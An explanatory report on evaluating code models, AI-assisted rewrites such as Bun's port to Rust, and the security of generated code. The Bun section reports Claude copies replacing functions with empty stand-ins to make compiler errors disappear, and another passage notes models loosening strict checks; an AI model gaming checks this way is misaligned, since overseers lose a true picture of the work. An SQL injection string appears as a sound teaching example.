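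Some leaderboards therefore rank combinations of model and scaffold. A newer benchmark of scientific work from the Terminal-Bench team lists both for every score. The November 2026 leaderboard for Kotlin, JetBrains' programming language, also includes costs. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of the tasks at an average of 84 cents each. JetBrains' agent Junie, using a mixture of Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, solved 69.7% at 35 cents each.

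### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

A program can pass every test and still be unsuitable for a project. It may duplicate existing code or change unrelated files. Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

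The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, and Cognition applies them in several ways:

- Software runs hidden tests of the program's behaviour. When valid solutions can differ in details such as function names, a language model first adapts the tests to the solution. This avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.
- The agent has to write tests of its own, and software runs them on the original, faulty code. If they pass there, they don't detect the fault.
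- Software checks which files the agent changed and how much it added.
- A language model reviews the quality of the code against written instructions.

Each criterion either blocks a merge or affects only the quality score. One task in a C++ project was to add a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. This printed the right text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The task's author had made correct use of the function a blocking criterion, so the solution failed.

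A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution passes, and its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, which may be less than 100%. An average score of 45% therefore means that at least 45% of the solutions passed, and probably more.

Grading with a language model introduces its own errors. To find them, the person who wrote each task tried to get a high score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good but unusual one to see whether it would fail. According to the company's own analysis, FrontierCode accepted wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro did.

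Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. It covers 55% more projects and includes more kinds of work, such as security repairs and making programs faster. The reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria check how thorough the agent was. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, the agent is supposed to repair both. Cognition published these scores, each for the model's best reasoning setting:

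| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models more clearly, with scores spread over 28 points compared with 11 on version 1.1. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, so the company does not seem to have designed the test to favour its product. SWE-2 still beat Kimi K3, the model it was built from, by about six points on both versions. This suggests that its additional training taught it something more general than how to pass the older test.

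Newer models have already scored higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports a top score of 49.1%, for Fable 5.2. In Cognition's comparison, published with SWE-2.1 later that month, Gemini 4 Neon scored about 20 points more than Gemini 4 Argon had in October. Opus 5.5 scored 1.8 points more in that comparison than it had four weeks earlier, so a gap of a point or two between models may mean little.

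Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but offers to evaluate other developers' models. Outsiders therefore cannot audit the tests as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "not enough info".

### Running an evaluation of one's own

Public scores may not predict how well a model will do on a particular team's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

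A programming team can build a similar evaluation from its own records of bugs and repairs:

1. Choose recent tasks from private projects. The repairs should be newer than the models' training data, and the tasks should resemble the work that the team wants to hand over. Keep the original descriptions, even if they are brief, because an agent will have to work from descriptions like these.
2. Write hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Try them on a correct solution with a different design and on a lazy, incomplete one. If the first fails or the second passes, change the tests.
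3. Remove the project's later history and block access to the internet, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, so that the agent cannot look up the repair.
4. Use the scaffold that the team's programmers will use, with the same version, instructions, tools and token limit for every run. To compare models, change only the model.
5. Decide in advance how to count refusals, crashes and runs that exceed the limit.
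6. Run each task several times, record the cost, and report the results with a margin of error.

Rogge (2026) writes in *Evaluating agents on the Hub* that running an agent benchmark usually requires a workstation, access to several services and a laptop that stays awake for a day. Evaluators can also rent the computing power.

The margin of error is larger than many people expect. Suppose that an agent attempts 50 tasks once and solves 30 of them, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how much this result would typically vary between sets of similar tasks, is

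√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 46% to 74%. The team knows that the agent can solve a good share of such tasks, but not whether it would solve half of them or nearly three-quarters.

Running the same tasks again reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. Suppose the agent always solves 25 tasks, never solves 15, and solves the other 10 half of the time. Five runs of each task would reduce the margin from 13.6 points to 12.4. Treating the 250 runs as 250 separate tasks would give a margin of 6.1 points, which is too small because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the team chose. Repeated runs are still useful for finding tasks the agent solves only sometimes.

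Now suppose that another model solves 35 of the same 50 tasks, or 70%. To compare the two, the team should look at the tasks on which they differ:

| | Second model solves it | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model solves it | 27 | 3 |
| First model fails | 8 | 12 |

The models had different results on 11 tasks, and the second model did better on 8 of them. If neither model were better, each of the 11 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. This result is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better, though it may well be. A team would need about 370 tasks to measure a 60% success rate to within five percentage points. With only 50, it could reasonably choose the cheaper or faster of these two models.

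## What the models can write, and how to choose one

Code models can write anything from the rest of a line to a whole application. These jobs require different abilities, so a model that is good at one may be a poor choice for another. Models also differ in speed, price, hardware requirements and licence, and these differences can matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

### From a single line to a whole application

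The smallest job is completion at the cursor. Suppose that a programmer has typed `price = ` above an existing line:

```python
price = 
total = price * quantity
```

The model should add `item["price"]` and stop. It needs infilling and the names used elsewhere in the file. It also has to be fast, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed the line. A common failure is to repeat the `total` line. The programmer will notice that immediately, but a plausible wrong name such as `item["cost"]` is easier to miss.

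To write a function from a description, a model often needs knowledge that the description leaves out. Asked for a function that recognises leap years, it might write `return year % 4 == 0`. This is right for 2024 but wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if divisible by 400. Tests reveal the mistake only if they include a year like 1900.

Models can also write tests, which requires working out what a program should do as well as what it does. A model that reads the faulty leap-year function might produce this test:

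```python
assert is_leap_year(1900) == True
```

If a model writes a test to match a faulty function, the test passes until someone corrects the function. Microsoft's .NET team met this problem while using GitHub's Copilot agent over ten months. According to daily.dev, almost two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and the team warned that generated tests may record incorrect behaviour as correct.

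Small differences between programming languages can make translated code look right but behave differently from the original. For example, `-7 // 2` gives −4 in Python because Python rounds the result down, while the similar Rust expression `-7 / 2` gives −3. The best way to find such mistakes is to run both versions on the same inputs.

For database queries, a model has to know how the tables are organised and what they contain. This query, in the database language SQL, is meant to list customers who have never placed an order:

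```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

If even one order has no customer recorded, the query returns an empty list, because the database treats the missing value as a possible match for every customer. The query gives no error message, and a manager could easily take the empty list as good news.

Repairing a fault in a repository involves finding the right files, using tools and checking the result. An agent that misses a file might correct the total on a shop's payment page but not the separate calculation for emailed invoices. The .NET team's maintainers merged 535 of a coding agent's 878 pull requests. The success rate was 84.7% for cleaning up or removing code and 54.5% for improving performance, which takes more judgement. Proper setup instructions raised the overall rate from 41.7% to about 71%. Microsoft notes that the repository contains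 millions of lines of code, so these results come from a demanding project.

Building a whole application also requires deciding what it should do. A request for a village hall booking website might not specify what should happen when two people try to book the same hour at once. The site could then work in a demonstration but accept both bookings in real use. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, argues that agents are better suited to rewriting an existing application, because the old version serves as a specification. Two large rewrites from 2026 support this, though both also show how much checking is still needed.

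### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Bun had small memory leaks and occasional crashes, many of which came from code that released memory too early, twice or never. Rust prevents many of these errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. For much of the work he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a general model. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

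He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the change without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.

At first none of the code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some copies of Claude replaced functions with empty stand-ins to get rid of them. Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

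The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million comparisons. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read much of the code alongside the original, but not all of it.

The tests still missed 19 faults, all of which have since been repaired. One involved assertions, which are checks that programmers put in a program. Zig evaluates the contents of `assert` in every version of the program, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of the version that users receive. In one place, the expression inside the assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so Bun worked in the programmers' test version but failed for some users.

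Sumner reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. Bun's memory use when building the same project 2,000 times fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. But the 11 days cover only the time until the tests passed. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) counted 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot on 27 July, up from 1,277 less than three weeks earlier. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists several release dates that Sumner announced and missed. The release also included many new features, so the port was probably not the only reason for the delay.

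### GitHub's Copilot rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs Copilot's agents from TypeScript to Rust more gradually, as Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the move, according to Engineer's Codex. Toub put his own time at about three weeks and estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

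| | Bun | Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days until all tests passed | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Supervision | One engineer | One lead engineer, with a team |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Main checks | Existing tests and reviews by Claude | Automated tests and human review |

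Toub used Copilot itself for the work. Copilot offers models from several companies, so its name doesn't identify the model behind the port.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which works out to an average of more than 6,000 lines of new code each. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The team therefore had to rely on tests to catch much of what a reviewer might have found.

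Existing tests may not be enough for a system with many users, because people come to rely on behaviour that nobody intended or tested. Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its Claude API from Python to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote the first version of the central part in about a week, and checking it was harder. The company compared the new service with the old one and had teams of agents trace the differences.

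How the work is organised matters too. When Chacon set out to rewrite the version-control program Git in Rust, he expected to finish in a few days by running agents in loops, but this didn't work.

### Specialised or general

Qwen3-Coder-Next and the general model Qwen3-Next make a useful comparison because they have the same size and started from the same base model. These are some of the scores in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*:

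| Test | Task | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider-Polyglot | Edit code in several languages | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| EvalPlus | Write short Python functions | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| BIRD-SQL | Write database queries | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| Spider | Write database queries | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| FullStackBench (English) | Solve varied programming problems | 62.3 | 60.6 |
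| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 69.6 | 83.1 |
| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions | 87.9 | 87.7 |

Specialisation helped most with editing code and solving difficult problems, but it slightly lowered the score for short functions. For database queries, it lowered one score and raised the other, so a team that mainly wants SQL should try both models on its own queries. General knowledge hardly changed. The mathematics score rose, whereas Code Llama had got worse at mathematics. The Qwen Team takes the rise as evidence that reasoning about code carries over to mathematics. It may, but the additional training also included web pages about mathematics, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

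The Qwen Team designed Qwen3-Coder-Next for agents, but its agent tests compare the model with other companies' models rather than with Qwen3-Next. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 70.6% in the SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 36.2% against 57.3% in one scaffold. The Qwen Team acknowledges that the model is weaker on large, complex projects and at designing user interfaces, and that it sometimes needs more steps to reach a solution. Since the strongest general models have improved further, the main reasons to choose a specialised model are now practical.

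### Speed, cost and hardware

Speed is essential for code completion, because a programmer waiting for the model to finish a line notices a delay of half a second. It is less important for longer jobs such as fixing a bug, where an agent can work for an hour.

The price of a model should include the cost of its failures. On the Kotlin leaderboard described earlier, Junie's mixture of models cost 49 cents less per task than Claude Code with Opus 5.5, but it failed 5.6 more tasks per hundred. The two are equally expensive if finding and redoing a failed task costs $8.75 (0.056 × $8.75 = $0.49). That pays for only a few minutes of a programmer's time, so Claude Code with Opus 5.5 may well be cheaper overall.

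People who run a model on their own hardware first need enough memory for its parameters. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion of them. Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, but users can round them to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. The memory required is then

80 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 40 billion bytes

or 40 gigabytes, compared with 160 at 16 bits. The model needs some more for the text it is processing, and that amount grows with the length of the input. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes cannot hold the whole model, but a workstation with 64 gigabytes of suitable memory can.

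Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The computation for a token is roughly proportional to the parameters used, so the model needs about 3/80 of the arithmetic it would need if all of them were active. All 80 billion must still be ready, because the next token may require different blocks and the router selects them only when it reaches that token. Leaving some on a disk would save memory, but loading them when needed would make the model much slower.

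The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama needs less memory than Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 17 gigabytes at 4 bits, but about 11 times as much computation per token, because it uses every parameter for every token.

Running a model locally also helps keep code private, since nothing has to leave the machine. However, if the model works as an agent with internet access, the commands it runs can still send data elsewhere. A company that uses a hosted model should check what the provider stores and whether it trains on customers' code.

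### Infilling, input length and licences

A model's size doesn't show whether it can complete code at the cursor. Meta, for example, trained the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama to fill gaps in code, but not the 34-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-Coder-Next can return the missing code as an edit to the existing code, and the Qwen Team supplies a program that converts such edits into the form that code editors expect.

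A longer input limit helps only up to a point. Qwen3-Coder-Next accepts 262,144 tokens, but at ten tokens per line, Bun's Zig code would come to more than five million. The whole project wouldn't fit within any ordinary limit, so an agent still has to search for the relevant files.

An open-weight model's licence determines what people may do with it:

- Code Llama has Meta's own licence. It allows most commercial use, but very large companies need separate permission, and nobody may use the model's output to improve a competing language model.
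- StarCoder has an OpenRAIL licence, which allows commercial use but prohibits certain purposes, such as generating malware. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions.
- Many recent models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict the purpose. People who redistribute the model must keep the licence and the required notices.

All three may be acceptable to a company that only wants help with its own software. The differences matter more to a company that plans to build the model into a product or train another model on its output.

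### Three common cases

For completion in an editor, a small specialised model with infilling is the best choice. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports that the custom model it trained for this purpose outperformed a small general model from OpenAI at filling gaps in HumanEval solutions. GitHub was evaluating its own model, but the result is plausible because a small model has little capacity to spare for other subjects. A larger model might write better code, but its suggestions would often arrive too late.

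Someone who needs to work offline with private code should first check how much memory the machine has. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a good candidate for a machine with 64 gigabytes, while a 12-billion-parameter model such as Mellum2.1 takes about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A general open-weight model of similar size, such as Qwen 3.6, is also worth testing on a few dozen of one's own tasks, because the specialised model may not do better, especially if the work is mainly short functions.

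For long tasks in a large repository, the best choice is usually one of the strongest general models, if company policy allows sending the code to an outside provider. GitHub tested Copilot's agent software with general Claude and GPT models. It completed about as many tasks as the model developers' own agent software and used fewer tokens in most configurations, so a team can lower its costs by switching agent software while keeping the same model. If the code must stay in-house, the closest substitute is a large general model with open weights, such as Kimi K3, but it needs far more memory than an ordinary workstation has.

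## How often generated code is vulnerable, and why

Code is vulnerable when an attacker can make it do something its programmers never intended. Functional tests seldom reveal this, because they mostly use the kind of input that ordinary users supply. Suppose that a programmer asks for a function that looks up a website's users by name, and a model writes this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
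    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A test that looks up `Alice` passes. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the function then sends this query to the database:

```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is always true, so the database returns the details of every user. This attack is called SQL injection. The safe version keeps the visitor's text separate from the command:

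```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it looks like SQL. Both versions give the same result for `Alice`. The name `O'Brien` would have caused an error in the first version, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early. A test would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to include such a name.

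### Why models write insecure code

Models learn from public code, and collections such as The Stack v2 contain many files with known flaws. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found signs that models repeat such flaws from memory. Their security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six coding agents on tasks taken from existing projects. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 reproduced the most code word for word.

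Requests usually describe what a program should do but not what it should prevent. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with an added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. In a smaller study funded by the security company Checkmarx, a similar reminder added between 1 and 8 points on tasks in real projects (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). The missing request therefore explains some of the failures, but most tasks still did not produce working and secure code when the request mentioned security.

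Training a model with test results as the reward may not make its code any safer. If the only test looks up `Alice`, the safe and unsafe versions of `find_user` earn the same reward, so the training does not favour the safe one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this focus on passing tests may be why agents neglect security, though they did not test the idea. Security tests like those in some of Qwen3-Coder-Next's training tasks help only with the flaws they cover.

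Finally, an agent tends to follow the existing patterns in the project it is working on. If the project's functions build queries by joining strings, a new function that does the same will look consistent with them.

### The first measurements

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues (2021), who had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations associated with serious weaknesses. Kadam reports that about 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose situations in which a mistake was likely to be dangerous, so this is not an estimate for ordinary code. Outside the laboratory, Fu and colleagues found 43 types of weakness in code on GitHub that came from Copilot and two similar assistants.

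BigCode used some of the same situations to test StarCoder2 in 2024. Each model wrote 25 programs for each of 40 situations, 23 in C and 17 in Python. The table gives the share of syntactically valid programs that contained the weakness in question:

| Parameters | StarCoderBase | StarCoder2 | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 24.6% | 12.2% | – |
| 7B | 26.5% | 39.8% | 21.7% |
| 13B or 15B | 35.6% | 39.2% | 30.2% |

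The two larger StarCoder2 models had the highest rates of vulnerable code for their size, even among models not shown here. BigCode suggested that this might be because they write more programs that work, since a program that does nothing useful has little for an attacker to exploit. That is plausible, but the test checked only whether the programs were valid, not whether they worked, and nearly all the models produced about 90% valid code. Researchers need to test function and security together to distinguish secure programs from broken ones.

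### Newer models on single functions

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, ran functional and security tests on the same programs using CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The tasks cover 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered types of software weakness. In each task, a model completes a function from its opening code and a description that does not mention security. Software then runs the functional tests on the completed function and tries an input designed to trigger the weakness.

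The team tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive releases from each. With 100 programs per task, this made 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest large model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. None closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure:

| Developer | First large model | Newest large model | Change in the gap, in points |
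|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) |

The remaining gap ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's gap stayed almost the same even though its models became much safer, because they also became better at writing working code. The share of their programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%.

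Three of the 32 models were specialised for code. The larger Qwen 3 Coder, with 480 billion parameters, was clearly the least secure of Alibaba's three large models on six of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. The later general model, Qwen 3.5, did better on all six. On a single attempt, the coder's overall gap was no different from that of the earlier general Qwen 3, but it was 7.4 points wider when the researchers counted a task as secure if at least one of 50 attempts worked and was secure. So on some tasks the coder almost never found a secure solution. The smaller Qwen 3 Coder had about the same gap as the larger one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code had a slightly narrower single-attempt gap than the general Kimi K2.

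These results don't show that specialisation makes code less secure, because a lack of reasoning could also explain the difference. The Qwen coders were the only Alibaba models in the study that did not reason before answering, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code does reason.

Almost every model failed on log injection. Many programs record messages in a log file, one per line, and the generated Python code typically did so like this:

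```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If an attacker's message contains a line break, the attacker can make the text after it look like a genuine entry. Removing line breaks from the message would prevent this. Models also almost always failed to prevent a similar weakness in the headers of web responses. GPT-5 was an exception. More than half of its working programs were secure, which shows that a model can avoid this weakness.

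Whether a model writes secure code often depends on what the language or its libraries make easiest. In one group of tasks, a program has to check the signature on a login token. The safe approach is to fix the signing algorithm in advance so that an attacker cannot choose it. The Python library requires this, and only 4% of working Python programs were vulnerable, compared with 73% in Go. When the task was to read YAML files, 80% of Python programs were vulnerable, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most programs used, whereas the JavaScript library was safe by default.

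A newer model can also reintroduce an old weakness. Earlier models wrote search code that compared text directly with the user's search term, but the newest large models from three developers wrote code that treated the term as a pattern. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can make the search take an extremely long time. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model in the study, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses.

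CWEval was public before most of these models came out, so some of the improvement may come from training on its tasks. It also has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so the overall trend is better supported than any single comparison between languages or weaknesses.

### Agents on real projects

The results are much worse when agents work on code with a history of serious faults. Wu and colleagues built LSCBench from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 from company software written in Java. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks: filling in the missing function, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the code should do. Agents could build and run the project but had no internet access and could not see the tests. Before using a task, the team checked that the original code passed the functional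 tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.

The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but they passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% (Kimi K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5). Even Fable 5 handled the same vulnerability correctly in all three tasks only about 12% of the time.

One of Kimi K3's attempts shows how a careful agent can still miss a flaw. The model had to rebuild a Java file that imports data in YAML format. It read 11 other files, wrote 207 lines and created its own tests, which grew to 33 checks and helped it find and fix a bug with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because its YAML reader let the uploaded file choose which kinds of Java object to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe mode and passed.

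Agents did best on memory safety, with an average functional-and-secure rate of 34.3%. Careful programming already includes the necessary checks, such as whether a position lies within a list. The average was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where the code must withhold certain data. These failures result partly from the test's design, because the instructions never stated who was allowed to see what and the agents could not ask. A human programmer given the same instructions would also have to guess, although an experienced one might recognise that a password or private address needs protection.

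The agents completed fewer tasks when they had to rebuild a larger part of the project, but their functional-and-secure rate was at least as high as for single functions. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in a single function tends to recreate the original design, including its flaw, while an agent with more freedom may choose a safer one.

The researchers deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so the rates are a poor guide to routine work. Some of the researchers belong to the Qwen Team, whose Qwen3.8-Max model helped write the tests and instructions. That model's own rate was 22.0%, in the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

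Other tests of larger programs give similar results. BaxBench has models write the server side of a web application and then attacks it. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's working programs. SusVibes gives agents 186 tasks in real Python projects. In Kadam's own tests, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten of these tasks, although security improved with general ability across 13 models. The Checkmarx-funded study combined SusVibes with an older test of short programs. Four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were also free of the intended flaw.

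### Veracode's figures

Many articles about generated code quote Veracode, a security company that regularly tests models. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about their code. Its test has 80 tasks in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java, with no mention of security in the prompts, and checks for four kinds of flaw.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. Coding models averaged 51% and general models 52%, which suggests that specialisation makes little difference. But both figures are below the overall average, so Veracode must have used different sets of models or a different way of averaging. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for those that don't. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports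 that the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 scored 68%.

Pass rates for individual flaws varied widely around the average. Models passed 87% of the time on cryptography and 83% on SQL injection, the flaw in `find_user`. They passed only 12% of the time on log injection and 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser.

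In its 29 October update, Veracode (2026) reported that the average had risen to 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since the series began in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the results by flaw and found that the rates for cryptography and SQL injection had barely moved, while the rate for cross-site scripting had risen from 15% to 18%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from log injection, the only other flaw in the test.

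The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The choice of models affects the average, and the October average covers 18 models, while the summer edition added 11. Veracode also gives the previous record as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the November before. Compared with that score, the best result rose by one percentage point in a year.

### Why the rates differ

The studies disagree partly because they divide by different totals. On LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was also secure on 24.7%. A headline could say that 25% of tasks ended in working, secure code, that 64% ended in working but vulnerable code (89.1 − 24.7), or that 72% of the working code was vulnerable (64.4 ÷ 89.1). All three describe the same result. The published figures need similar care:

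| Test | What the model writes | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-5.6 Sol | Single short functions | 13% working but vulnerable | All programs |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Parts of real projects | 64% working but vulnerable | All tasks |
| SusVibes, leading agents | Features in Python projects | About 40% working but vulnerable | All tasks |
| BaxBench | Server side of web applications | About half vulnerable | Working programs only |
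| Veracode, October 2026 | Code prone to one of four flaws | 38% with a flaw | All tasks |

The first two rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. The model and the total are the same, and both tests attack the running program, yet one rate is five times the other. The difference more likely comes from LSCBench's tasks, which are difficult vulnerabilities from real projects, than from how the model worked. GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent on LSCBench and wrote single functions on CWEval, but the agents' code was no less secure when they had more to write.

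Researchers also find flaws in different ways, some with a static analyser and others by running the program and attacking it. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 28,984 working programs, and the methods disagreed on 36.8%. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that an attack broke into. It also flagged 27% of those that withstood the attack, though some of these may have had a weakness that the attack did not reach. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that found an even larger difference. The analyser CodeQL detected the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while people reading the same code found it in 74%.

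Live attacks can also miss flaws. When Yu and colleagues tried variations of an attack on some of the tasks, 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attack failed against the variations. Vulnerability rates based on live attacks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the tasks they cover.

### How existing flaws spread

Two studies from November 2026 changed the code around a task but not the task itself. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, began with 96 tasks in which an agent adds a web application to a project that already contains others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones. Compared with an empty project, the agents' rate of correct and secure applications fell by an average of 3.4 points when the existing applications had security flaws and rose by 4.4 points when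 they were secure.

The effect was much larger when the agent needed the existing code to do its job. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory fault and asked agents to replace it. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, which the researchers prepared in two versions, for instance with and without a check that data fits the space reserved for it. All five agents wrote secure replacements less often with the insecure version than with the secure one, by 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 91% to 42%. The study used only 20 pairs of tasks. The researchers chose tasks with similar code nearby, so the average fall of 35.4 points is probably larger than it would be in a typical project.

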